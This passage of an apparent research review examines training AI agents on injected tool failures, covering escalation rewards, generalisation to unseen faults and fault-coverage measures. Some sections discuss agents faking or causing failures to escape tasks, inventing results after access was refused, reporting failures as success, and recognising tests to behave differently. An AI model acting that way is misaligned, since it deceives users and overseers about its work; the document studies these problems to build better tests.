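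Chen and colleagues did not add a bonus for escalating, the obvious remedy, because it could encourage agents to stop too early. Some arithmetic supports their worry. In the last phase of their training, 25% of tasks had no working route. If escalating on those tasks had earned a full point, an agent that escalated on every task at the first error would have averaged 0.25. Leaving partial credit aside, an agent that never escalated would have had to complete a third of the other tasks to match it. Before training, the small model passed between 20% and 32% of solvable tasks under faults, depending on which tools it had, so it could have scored higher by always escalating at the first error.

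They relied on written instructions instead, which told the agent to escalate a case only after it had tried retrying and switching. The share of attempts that ended in escalation still rose from 23.7% to 33.3% after they introduced tasks with no working route. They don't claim that the agent escalated in the right cases, and they point out that their reward can't show whether it learned to stop.

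Chen and colleagues try to limit the opposite habit, excessive retrying, with two penalties. They reduce the reward for a completed task by 0.02 for every turn after the twelfth, down to a floor of 0.3, and they cut it for repeated identical calls. When they removed a separate constraint that kept the policy from drifting too far, training collapsed within 25 to 30 rounds, with the rate of repetition above 80%. An agent can avoid the penalty on identical calls by changing one argument slightly and trying again. Kraishan's untrained models seldom repeated a call exactly.

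A grader can also reward the wrong recovery. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a model earns full credit for retrying after any of the six errors, including a refusal for lack of permission. Woo and colleagues count such a refusal as a reason to stop, since retrying doesn't grant the permission. Rewarding every retry is harmless in a test where the error is always temporary, but an agent trained that way could learn to keep retrying requests it has no permission to make.

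An agent rewarded for escalating might also report a failure that never happened, or cause one, to get out of the task. At the support desk, it could look up an order number that doesn't exist and tell the customer the order system is down. The signs would be escalations in runs where the injector's log shows no fault, or errors that follow calls the agent had no reason to make. A grader that checks the agent's account against the log can withhold the reward in both cases.

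Agents in use often make the opposite error and report a failure as a success. In 17.3% of Kaynar and colleagues' runs with a planned fault, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. In a small test by Woo and colleagues, a data service refused access, but two coding agents without the recovery notes still wrote a results file in 33% and 50% of runs, with contents they must have made up. Neither experiment gave credit for stopping, so we can't tell from them whether such a bonus would lead agents to invent failures.

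Programmers respond to incentives, even though their programs don't seek reward. If a team is judged by its service's reported crash count, someone may write a handler that catches and discards every error. The count then falls, but the failures continue unnoticed until another programmer reads the handler.

### Recognising the exercise

An agent might also learn to tell injected faults from real ones and behave differently. This is a form of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by asking the model, by reading its written reasoning, or by looking for a signal in its internal activity.

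In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, measured how often a model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models, and a simple classifier could detect a signal of being tested in all of them. Its best scores were above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Olmo family, whose developers publish checkpoints from several stages of training, the signal was present before any fine-tuning, grew while the model learned from example answers, and then stayed level. A model's internal signal of being tested and its written signs of awareness therefore seem able to change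 at different times.

Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less settled. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results. In the work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, while another group found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Awareness of being tested may also affect behaviour when the model never mentions it, so a reasoning transcript that doesn't mention testing is only limited reassurance.

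This comparison is between evaluation and normal use, not between injected and real timeouts, and an agent could be good at the first distinction and poor at the second. But injected faults can carry their own clues. A message may report a timeout "after 30s" although the reply came back at once, which an agent able to read a clock could notice. The order look-up may report that its server is down while another tool reads the same database without trouble. If the agent learned that such faults are exercises and that exercises can always be solved, it might keep a customer waiting through a real outage.

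One way to remove such clues is to make the failure genuine. Kaynar and colleagues produced some of their faults with real components, for example by locking a file so that the operating system itself refused to open it. Trainers could also test whether an agent can tell injected faults from real ones. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures both how well models recognise evaluations and how easy each evaluation is to recognise, and the same kind of comparison could be run on records of real and injected faults. If the agent can tell them apart, a tester would have to compare how well it recovers from the faults it recognises with how well it recovers from the others.

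Software can recognise a test too, if someone programs it to. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and fully applied the pollution controls only during the test. Engineers had written this condition into the software, where investigators could look for it.

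## Do agents trained on injected faults cope with faults they have not seen?

Suppose the shop trains its support-desk agent on injected timeouts and then deploys it. The failures it meets can differ from those in training in four ways. The task may be new, if a customer wants to exchange a kettle and the agent has only practised refunding headphones. The domain may be new, if the company moves the agent to flight bookings, where the tools and rules are different. The wording may be new, if the order look-up reports "deadline exceeded" instead of "request timed out". The type of fault may be new, if the look-up returns last week's price instead of timing out. An agent can cope with any one of these changes and fail at the others, so a claim that it generalises means little unless we know which changes were tested.

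An agent may cope with a new type of fault if a recovery it has already learned also works there. For example, an agent that has learned to repeat a call after a timeout may also do well the first time a service replies that it is receiving too many requests, because waiting and calling again works in both cases. But practice at retrying doesn't prepare the agent to check a wrong price that arrives with no error message.

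Besides the training experiments by Zhou and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Chen, Cai and colleagues, two studies bear on the question. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built OpenAgent, a simulated world of map queries and calculations in which they could change one feature of the tools or the tools' replies at a time. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on more than 50,000 example transcripts containing failures and recoveries. The five tests differ in what was new to the agents.

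| Study | New tasks | New domains | New wording | New fault types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Not separated | Not separated | Yes: no runtime errors in training |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chen, Cai and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not separated | Not separated |
| Lv and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Tool names and reply formats | Yes |
| Vuddanti and colleagues | Yes | Not separated | Not separated | Claimed, with weak evidence |

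None of the five papers reports training an agent with reinforcement learning on one set of injected tool failures and then testing it on a different set, which would be the most direct test. The evidence on new fault types comes from related experiments.

### Precedents in vision and robotics

Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) tested this question directly in image recognition. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, they trained classifiers on pictures with one kind of distortion and tested them on others. The networks beat human observers on the distortion they had trained on but did very badly on the rest. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not make a network robust to uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount.

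Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) later reported more encouraging results in *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions*. Adding noise of a carefully tuned strength during training helped classifiers handle many corruptions they had not been trained on. Robustness to unseen corruptions therefore depends partly on the type and strength of the training noise.

Overfitting can occur even when training and testing use the same kind of fault. In adversarial training, each training image gets the small change that most confuses the classifier. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that after a certain point, further training improved the classifier on altered training images but made it worse on altered images it had not seen. Stopping training at the right time matched the gains of almost all the more complex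 algorithms published by then. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, later reduced this overfitting by varying the training images more and averaging the network's weights during training.

Roboticists have tried to prepare robots for the real world through domain randomisation, which varies a simulator's textures, masses or friction at random in every episode so that reality looks like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a version that widened the ranges of variation as the robot improved. The trained hand could still turn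 the cube while wearing a rubber glove, which the simulation had never included.

Zhou and colleagues borrowed this method for agents, varying tool names, descriptions and requests in place of friction and texture.

### New tasks, same faults

The best evidence on new tasks comes from Chen and colleagues. They used 937 retail customer-service tasks for training and held out another 402 for testing. They injected the same nine types of fault in both sets. Six come with an error message: a timeout, a refusal because of too many requests, a server error, rejected credentials, a garbled reply and a changed data format. In the other three, the tool returns partial, out-of-date or false data with no error message.

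A 4-billion-parameter model was tested before and after training, with and without the written memory described earlier. The memory contains estimates of recovery, a list of which tools can replace one another, and rules for retrying and escalating. One test gave the agent the benchmark's original tools, and another added five alternatives.

| Agent | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, extra tools |
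|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Trained | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Untrained, with memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, with memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the original tools, faults lowered the untrained agent's score by 44.2 points. Training recovered 6.3 of those points, or about 25 more tasks out of 402. This is a real gain on new tasks, but only about a seventh of the loss. The memory recovered 16.8 points without changing the agent's weights. Once the agent had the memory, training added only 3.9 points with the original tools and 1.9 with the extra ones.

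An 8-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. With the original tools, its score rose from 33.3% to 37.4% with training alone, 39.3% with the memory alone and 41.4% with both. Chen and colleagues trained each model once, so this second model is the closest they have to a repeat of the experiment. The results are better evidence that training gives a modest gain than they are of the gain's exact size.

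The training method also mattered. Under faults, the untrained small model passed 23.2% of all 1,339 tasks, which include those used for training. Without the memory, it passed 24.0% after standard supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example transcripts, and 23.0% after standard reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues then varied the severity of the same nine faults. Their injector normally allows at most two random failures in a row on one tool and at most five in a whole task. They tightened and loosened both limits together.

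| Failures allowed in a row / per task | Untrained, no memory | Trained, with memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 3 | 23.9% | 52.2% | 28.3 points |
| 2 / 5 (as in training) | 21.6% | 43.8% | 22.2 points |
| 3 / 7 | 21.9% | 41.8% | 19.9 points |

The trained agent's advantage shrinks as failures last longer, but it remains when the limit is looser than the one in training. It also remains when failures are rarer. When 95% of calls went through cleanly instead of 60%, the trained agent with memory passed 62.2% of tasks, against 53.2% for the untrained one. But only the trained agent had the memory in these comparisons, and the memory alone added 16.8 points in the main test, so most of the advantage here may come from the memory rather than the weights.

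The results by fault type give some indication of what the agent learned, although all nine types were in training. The untrained agent's pass rate ranged from 6.2% on server errors to 33.8% on false data, while the trained agent with the memory scored between 33.6% and 40.5% on every type. The memory accounted for most of the improvement on faults where an error message shows what has happened. On garbled replies it added 25.3 points, and training added only 1.0 more. On false data the memory lowered the score by 4.6 points, and the trained agent scored 10.5 points higher than the untrained one with the same memory. Training therefore seems to help most where the memory's written advice helps least, but Chen and colleagues report single estimates, without repeated evaluations.

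### New domains

The gain from fault training shrank when Chen and colleagues tested the retail-trained agent on other tasks without the memory. On 584 airline tasks, training raised the pass rate under faults by 2.7 points, or about 16 tasks. On a 200-task benchmark of multi-step function calls, it raised the pass rate by 1.5 points, or three tasks. On 114 telecom tasks, they found no gain distinguishable from noise. The small model passed only about a fifth of the telecom tasks even without faults, so better recovery could add little.

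Adding a memory written for the new domain raised the gains to 9.0 points on airline tasks and 5.0 on function calls. Training on retail tasks cannot teach an agent which airline tools can replace one another. This suggests that the trained weights hold some habits that carry over, such as trying again, but that much of what makes a recovery succeed is specific to a particular set of tools.

Chen, Cai and colleagues reported a more consistent improvement across domains. They trained models in automatically generated environments and tested them on two existing families of tasks. Some training attempts included disturbances: vague, contradictory or long-winded customers, and tools that failed or returned truncated, misleading or cluttered replies. Whenever the success rate on disturbed attempts came within 5 points of the rate on clean ones, the training program made the disturbances more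 frequent and severe.

The scores below compare models trained with this schedule to models trained by the same algorithm without disturbances. All scores are for disturbed tasks.

| Test domain | 8B model, trained without | 8B model, trained with | 32B model, trained without | 32B model, trained with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 31.80 | 36.40 | 37.72 | 43.20 |
| Airline | 32.50 | 38.00 | 39.00 | 46.00 |
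| Telecom | 34.43 | 38.38 | 39.25 | 43.42 |
| Food delivery | 16.00 | 21.50 | 23.75 | 28.75 |
| In-store services | 15.00 | 16.25 | 17.50 | 22.00 |
| Travel | 2.75 | 4.75 | 7.50 | 9.50 |

Training with disturbances helped in all twelve comparisons, by about 3.8 points on average for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. It also helped in all twelve comparisons on undisturbed versions of the same tasks, by about 1.3 and 1.8 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation for such consistent gains. The test tasks came from outside the generated training environments.

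But the test doesn't isolate tool faults. The disturbed benchmark, AgentNoiseBench, mixes difficult customers with faulty tools, as the training does, and Chen, Cai and colleagues give one score for both. An agent that had only become better at questioning vague customers would also score higher. The researchers also don't hold back any kind of disturbance from training. Several of them helped create AgentNoiseBench, so its disturbances may resemble those used in training more than they would if separate groups had designed them.

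Lv and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer, from looking up addresses to booking medical appointments. They kept the order of steps the same (search, select, confirm) and changed everything else. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by imitation on clean examples lost much of its accuracy, but the same model trained by reinforcement learning did not. Neither had trained on injected faults, so the result doesn't show how well they would recover from faults. It suggests that the training method, as well as the training data, affects how well skills carry over to new tasks.

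### New wording

Language models usually cope with rephrased requests. Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models on requests with typing errors or different phrasing, and on reworded tool descriptions. Averaged over these changes, no model lost as much as 5 points of accuracy. Lv and colleagues found that their trained models also understood tool replies that arrived as tables or raw logs instead of the structured text used in training.

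When Lv and colleagues kept a familiar tool name but rewrote the tool's description to forbid its use, the imitation-trained model often called the tool anyway. The model trained by reinforcement learning made this mistake less often. Both models made it more often as training continued.

These are changes to requests, tools and ordinary replies. None of these studies trained an agent on one error message and tested it on the same fault with a different message. There is some reason for caution, because when Woo and colleagues moved an unchanged error to a different place in the conversation, a few of their models without fault training changed their behaviour completely. Fault training could make an agent more tolerant of such changes by giving it practice with errors, or less tolerant by tying its response to one format.

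### New fault types: runtime errors

Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing agents on tool failures they had not seen in training. Each training example was fixed text containing a request, a list of tools and the one correct call. No tool ran during training, so none could time out. The reward depended on well-formed output with the right tool name and arguments.

They altered this text in 16 ways. Four introduced typing errors or rephrased requests and descriptions, six added confusing tools, such as a second tool with the same name, and six attached misleading labels about cost or speed. They then tested the model on six runtime errors. In each test, they returned the error after the model's first call and graded what the model did next.

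All the models compared have 3 billion parameters and the same starting point. The drop in accuracy given earlier was 31.5 points after training on clean text and 23.1 after training on altered text, which is 8.4 points, or about 27%, smaller. Zhou and colleagues call this their most surprising finding.

Before any of this training, runtime errors lowered the starting model's accuracy by 23.7 points, almost exactly as much as after training on altered text. Much of the 27% therefore comes from repairing damage that clean training had done. The size of a drop can also mislead, because a model that improves on ordinary tasks but not on faulty ones will show a larger drop without having become worse at recovery. Comparing accuracy under each error is fairer.

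| Error after the first call | Starting model | Trained on clean text | Trained on altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Too many requests | 19.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Rejected credentials | 19.6% | 10.6% | 21.6% |
| Server error | 39.7% | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Garbled reply | 54.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
| Reply in the wrong format | 35.7% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| Average | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

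By this measure, training on altered text improved the model by 4.1 points on average. The gain came from server errors, garbled replies and wrong formats, while performance on timeouts, request limits and credentials stayed about the same. Each error was tested on 199 tasks, so any single figure is uncertain by about 7 points either way. Zhou and colleagues report significance tests against the clean-trained model, not the starting model. Some transfer to new faults is likely, but it is smaller than one would infer from the 27% figure.

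### Giving up less often

Zhou and colleagues sorted the failed attempts into two main groups. Either the model made no call, often remarking that the tool seemed broken, or it made a call with the wrong name or arguments.

The model trained on clean data failed 808 of 1,194 tasks, making no call in 380 and a wrong call in 428. The model trained on altered text failed 702, making no call in about 240 and a wrong call in about 462. It therefore made no call on roughly 140 fewer tasks, and had 106 more successes and about 34 more wrong calls. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training on confusing inputs made the model more persistent.

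The counts fit that explanation, but the test rewards retrying whether or not it is wise. Each error occurs once and any correct retry earns full marks, so the best strategy is to repeat the call whatever the error message says. A short script that resends the original call after every error would raise the altered-text model's accuracy from the 41.2% it achieved by itself to roughly its error-free level of 64.3%.

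Retrying doesn't always work with real services. A caller who has sent too many requests usually has to wait, and a service that has rejected a caller's credentials will reject them again. These two errors account for about 43% of the improvement over the clean-trained model. OpenAI's o4-mini, a much stronger model, made a correct call after 62.3% of timeouts but only 9.5% of credential refusals. The score counts its other responses as failures, although stopping to report rejected credentials may be sensible. The extra wrong calls also matter because a wrong call at the support desk could refund the wrong order, which is worse than giving up.

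The experiment with misleading labels, described earlier, is a second test of transfer. Training on the other alterations produced a little over a third of the improvement that came from training on misleading labels directly.

### How training can weaken recovery

The starting model in Zhou and colleagues' experiment handled runtime errors better than the clean-trained one, and the same pattern held for all three small models they tested before and after reinforcement learning on clean tasks. Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose by 3 to 13 points, while accuracy under runtime errors fell by 1 to 5. Supervised training by imitation lowered accuracy under runtime errors far more. The same 3-billion-parameter model kept most of its ordinary accuracy, at 59.8%, but handled only 2.1% of runtime errors correctly, down from 37.1% before training.

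A model trained on examples in which every tool call succeeds may learn to act as though calls always succeed. Lv and colleagues saw this habit develop in their imitation-trained model. When a tool returned a notice that another tool had replaced it, the model often treated the notice as a successful result and continued with its plan, inventing whatever data it needed. When tools returned nothing, models trained by either method adapted less well the longer they trained.

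Training an agent without disturbances can improve its performance under disturbances while widening the gap between its disturbed and undisturbed scores. In tests by Chen, Cai and colleagues, reinforcement learning without disturbances raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on disturbed retail tasks from 24.12 to 31.80. It raised the score on undisturbed retail tasks even more, so the gap grew from 11.2 to 14.7 points. Training with disturbances brought the gap back to 11.2, with both scores higher than before. A test of fault training therefore needs the absolute scores of the starting model, a model trained without faults and the fault-trained model.

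### One kind of practice at a time

Lv and colleagues tried to repair the imitation-trained model by adding three kinds of altered examples. The first showed the agent responding correctly to unexpected feedback, such as a notice that a tool was obsolete. The second showed it refusing to continue after a fatal error. The third changed the names and descriptions of tools. The researchers trained one model on each kind and one on all three.

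The first three test columns below show the change in accuracy compared with unaltered tasks. The last shows the share of impossible tasks that the agent refused.

| Altered examples in training | Tool description forbids its use | Notice to use another tool | Order of steps reversed | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
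| Fatal errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Changed names and descriptions | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Each kind of training helped most on the test most like it. Training with unexpected feedback removed nearly all of the performance loss when the agent had to switch tools, but did almost nothing for refusals. Some training also helped on less similar tests. Training with changed tool names and descriptions helped when the steps had to happen in a new order, probably because the model had learned to read the descriptions instead of relying on memory. Training with unexpected feedback reduced the loss from misleading descriptions by 20 points.

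The experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and its training and testing were not fully separate. Lv and colleagues generated the training alterations without reference to the variations in the test, but their examples of training feedback include a notice to switch tools, which the second test also uses. The 42-point improvement on that test is better read as the effect of practising a fault than as transfer to a new one. The other entries in that row, where training and test differ more, are a better guide to transfer.

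### Looking up a similar failure

An agent can also respond to a new fault by consulting a record of old ones. Vuddanti and colleagues gave their agents a dictionary of more than 55 failures, each with a recommended recovery. When a call fails, their program finds the entry most similar to the error, and the agent carries out the recovery listed there. They had also trained the agents to imitate repairs made by GPT-5, an OpenAI model.

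On the paper's own benchmark, training combined with the dictionary raised the share of failures that agents recovered from from 23.8% to 89.7% for Google's Gemma-3-12B, and from 21.8% to 79.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Without the dictionary, the trained agents recovered from 61.4% and 48.6%. Both training and the dictionary made a large difference, but training added more for Gemma and the dictionary added more for Llama.

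Their evidence for unseen faults is much weaker. They describe a separate test with new requests and errors missing from the dictionary, and they report that agents kept 95.2% of their recovery performance on unfamiliar tools. But the recovery rates they give for this test match those in their main results to the first decimal place for all four models. That is hard to explain if the rates were measured separately, and it doesn't fit the 95.2% figure, which implies a drop. Errors missing from the dictionary could also have appeared among the 50,000 training examples.

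In this experiment, GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used in training, simulated the tools during testing and graded the results. An agent that had learned GPT-5's standard for a good recovery could score well for that reason alone. A test with real tool failures, or a grader that checked the final state of a database, would remove this advantage.

### Faults with no way out

Training on solvable tasks seems less likely to teach an agent to stop when a task is impossible than to teach it any other way of recovering from a fault. Lv and colleagues' untrained model refused 12.2% of tasks that a fatal error had made impossible. After imitation training on clean examples, it refused almost none. The model trained by reinforcement learning typically noticed the error and wrote that the tool seemed to be unavailable, but then gave an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues attribute this to a reward designed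 as if every problem had a solution.

The same is true of recovery practice, as their results for unexpected feedback show. A model can become good at switching tools when told to and still refuse only 1.7% of impossible tasks. Chen and colleagues included impossible episodes in training, but they had no way to score a correct refusal on the held-out tasks, so their scores of 26.4% and 40.8% cover only tasks with a solution. If the order look-up and every alternative to it failed at the same time, the shop could not predict from those scores whether its agent would pass the customer to a human or make up a refund.

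## What does it mean to cover the possible faults?

An agent may mishandle faults it has never practised, so the shop could try to have it practise on all of them. To know whether it had, the shop would need a measure of coverage. Engineers already use that word in two ways. Test coverage is the share of a program's code, or of a list of possible faults, that the tests exercise. The coverage factor is the probability that a system recovers, given that a fault has occurred. Training adds another concept, the span of the training mix, which is the set of faults that the injector produces with a probability above zero.

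Suppose the support desk's order look-up can fail in four ways, with these made-up figures for the trained agent:

| Fault | Share of field faults | In the tests | In training | Agent recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 50% | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Too many requests | 20% | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Server error | 20% | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Out-of-date record, no error message | 10% | Yes | No | 30% |

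The tests inject all four faults, so test coverage is 100%. The training mix includes three of the four. The coverage factor is the average recovery rate, weighted by each fault's share of the faults in the field, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.80.

These measures can change independently. If the shop deleted the test for out-of-date records, test coverage would fall to 75%, but the agent would recover as often as before. If the shop added those records to training, the training mix would include all four faults, but the 30% recovery rate might hardly rise.

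### Test coverage and the coverage factor

*Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* (2023) describes fault injection as a common way to raise test coverage by exploring a program's error-handling code. Some tools now use coverage to decide what to inject. The planner in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) measures coverage as the share of links in a graph that its faults have exercised, and it targets the remaining links while the tests run.

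A handler can still be wrong even if tests cover it. One short timeout runs the refund program's retry code but not the lines that hand the case to a human.

Arlat and colleagues estimate the coverage factor by experiment. Testers inject n faults, one per experiment, and count the N experiments in which the system recovers, so the estimate is N/n. To avoid bias, they should sample both the faults and the system's activity when each fault is injected from what is expected in operation. Because recovery takes time, Arlat and colleagues define coverage as a function C(t), the probability that the system has recovered within time t. Each experiment has to end, and any recovery that would have come later counts as a failure, so the estimate errs on the low side.

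The coverage factor, the share of faults a system recovers from, lets us use fault tests to estimate reliability. If faults occur in 10% of refund cases and the coverage factor is 0.80, then 90% of cases have no fault and another 8% recover from one. The remaining 2% fail because of a fault.

Rare faults increase the number of tests needed for the estimate. If testers picked 100 faults at random, in the proportions the shop sees in the field, only about 10 would be out-of-date records. *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations* (Powell, Cukier and Arlat, 1996) analyses an alternative in which testers divide the faults into classes, sample each class separately and combine the results.

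### One test per class

Most causes of failure are invisible to the program that made the call. An overloaded database, a crashed server and a cut cable can all leave the refund program waiting until its five-second timeout expires. The same timeout handler then runs, so one injected timeout tests the response to all of these causes. Causes that produce the same result form an equivalence class.

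Alvaro and Tymon take this argument further in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*. They point out that a caller sees every fault as an explicit error, a corrupted reply or a delay, so testers don't need to list the causes. They consider unit tests, which check one component at a time, adequate for errors and corrupted replies. They conjecture that injecting only delays, and only at the boundaries between components, would deal with most of the remaining bugs in fault handling.

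Testing one fault from each class is enough only if the classes are right. A timeout on the refund call triggers the same handler whether or not the payment has gone through, but a retry is safe only if it hasn't. An engineer who reads the handler can see that it doesn't check for an earlier payment, and she can write a separate test for a timeout that happens after the payment has gone through.

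### Tracing a success backwards

Faults also occur in combination. At Netflix, the App Boot request starts the app and loads a member's first list of videos. It involves dozens of internal services, with hundreds of places where something could fail. Testing every combination of these failures would take roughly 2^100 (about 10^30) experiments.

*Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) describes how Netflix used lineage-driven fault injection to avoid testing most of the possible faults. The method starts from a successful request and works out what the success depended on. It assumes that a system tolerates a fault only if it has another way to reach the same result, so the faults worth injecting are those that would block every way discovered so far.

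Suppose the shop's conventional refund program reads an order through the look-up service, which gets it from a database, and then calls the refund service. A programmer has also added a fallback to the account search, which reads the same database. The search for faults would go like this:

1. The tool records a successful refund that used the look-up, the database and the refund service. A fault in any of them might have prevented it.
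2. The tool makes the look-up fail. The refund still succeeds, because the program falls back to the account search, and the new record reveals this route.
3. The tool stops considering a look-up fault on its own. It adds a new candidate, a fault in both the look-up and the account search.
4. The tool tests that pair, then the database, then the refund service. Each of these faults prevents the refund, so the shop has to decide what the program should do instead.

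That makes four experiments out of 15 possible combinations of faults in four components. Nobody needs to inject a fault into the account search alone, because the normal route doesn't use it.

At Netflix, the search of App Boot finished after just under 200 experiments. It found 11 new critical failures that could stop members from watching videos, several of which required more than one fault at once. Some experiments that found no bug still narrowed the search. For example, when the tool disabled a cache that held a member's film lists, Netflix's servers rebuilt the lists from other services, and the tool added that route to its model.

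Netflix couldn't replay a real user's request, so Alvaro and colleagues sorted requests into equivalence classes and treated each new request as a repeat of an earlier one in its class. Ideally, two requests belong in the same class if the same combinations of faults make both fail. In practice, they grouped requests that used the same set of services. *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (2015) introduced the original prototype, which could certify that a program had no fault-handling bugs in runs up to a set length. The Netflix version uses less detailed records and is less precise.

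The search is quick because its results last. A program that fell back to the account search yesterday will do so today unless someone has changed it. New releases bring new bugs, as Alvaro and colleagues expected at Netflix, so a result holds only until the next relevant edit.

### Why the classes break down for an agent

An agent has no single handler for all timeouts. Some of Woo and colleagues' models responded differently when the same error appeared in a different message, and one of Zhou and colleagues' models improved on server errors that were not in its training. An agent may therefore respond differently to two forms of the same fault, and may respond correctly to a fault it was not trained on.

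Faults that look alike to an agent at one stage can differ at the next. Kraishan ran six models on 24 simulated multi-step tasks, in areas such as travel booking and file management, for 1,920 trials in total. Each trial had either no fault or one of four: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter that made the tool reject the call, or a plausible wrong value with no error message. The wrong value might be a number shifted by 20 to 60%, or a list with one item missing.

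Another model then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the tool's reply as a problem. This judge was not told which trials contained faults. To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of the simulated environment with that of a separate fault-free run by the same model. The table leaves out 226 trials in which the planned fault never fired.

| Fault | Agent reported a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
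|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value, no error message | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents reported 91.3% of announced faults and 58.8% of silent ones, in which the call returned a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded, so some of their reports of wrong values may have been correct by chance. If agents report problems at that rate regardless of what a reply contains, they detected only about 44% of the wrong values.

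Agents notice the three announced faults at rates within a point of one another, so these faults form a single class for detection, but they don't for recovery. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The result after a timeout is within this normal variation, but the result after the loss of a tool is far below it. A tester who injected only timeouts to represent all announced faults would have missed the poor recovery after the loss of a tool.

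Wrong values seem to do little harm by the recovery measure, but that measure compares only the state of the environment. If an agent reads a wrong balance and repeats it to a customer, the database doesn't change, so the measure misses the error. The detection rates may also be somewhat low, because an agent can notice a fault without writing anything about it.

Two plausible remedies made no clear difference to the result. Kraishan told one pair of models to check every tool reply, and their detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Models that reason at length before they answer noticed faults 9.3 points less often than versions without this reasoning and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. Alvaro and Tymon's plan to concentrate on delays would suit agents badly, because agents are least likely to notice corrupted replies.

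The variation between runs also limits lineage-driven fault injection. An agent that switches to the account search in one run may make up an order total in the next, so one success doesn't rule out the look-up fault as a cause of failure. A trainer could still use the method to find which faults leave a route to the order, because that depends on the tools rather than the agent. She would then know whether the agent ought to switch or escalate, but she would need repeated runs to learn how often it makes the right choice.

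### Rare faults get little practice

A tester can force a rare fault in every run, and an engineer may need to see it only once to write a handler. An agent in training gets practice with a fault in proportion to how often the injector produces it. If the fault occurs in 1 episode in 1,000, an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes meets it about 10 times. If the agent recovers in a fifth of those attempts, training has about two successes to reinforce.

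Training in groups can make the shortage worse. Suppose the 10,000 episodes consist of 1,250 tasks with eight attempts each. If the injector chooses the fault once per task, for all eight attempts, the agent has about a 29% chance of never encountering it. If the injector chooses separately for each attempt, the ten or so examples will mostly fall into different groups, and the program will compare each one with seven attempts that had no fault. This can penalise a correct escalation, as in the earlier example of clean and faulty attempts.

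The trainer can inject the fault more often and, if she knows the real rate, correct the resulting mix by reweighting. But more faults make the tasks harder to learn. Wu and colleagues trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on travel planning, with each tool call failing at a fixed probability between 0 and 10%. Every failure returned the same message saying that the tool was not available. They then tested the models with all tools working. Success changed little at failure rates up to 5% but fell clearly at 10%, where training was also slower and less stable. They attribute this to frequent failures leaving too few successful attempts to learn from.

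At a given failure rate per call, a longer task is more likely to include at least one failure. The successful example transcripts that Wu and colleagues used for earlier imitation training averaged about nine tool calls. Over nine calls, a 5% failure rate per call causes at least one failure in 37% of attempts, and a 10% rate does so in 61%.

Because the test had no faults, the experiment measured the harm from injecting them but not the benefit. The models trained at 5% or 10% may or may not have recovered from faults better than the others. The message may also have increased the harm by implying that a tool was gone. Failures were random and a second call would usually have worked, so an agent that believed the message would have given up a tool it needed.

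A fault rate of 10% is not a general limit either. Chen and colleagues spoiled 40% of calls in training, and their small model's score without faults barely changed. In the food-delivery test by Chen, Cai and colleagues, constant disturbances held a model back, but gradually increasing ones did not. How much the faults hurt a model seems to depend on the model, the task, the fault rate and how the trainer introduces the faults.

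### Choosing faults by the agent's results

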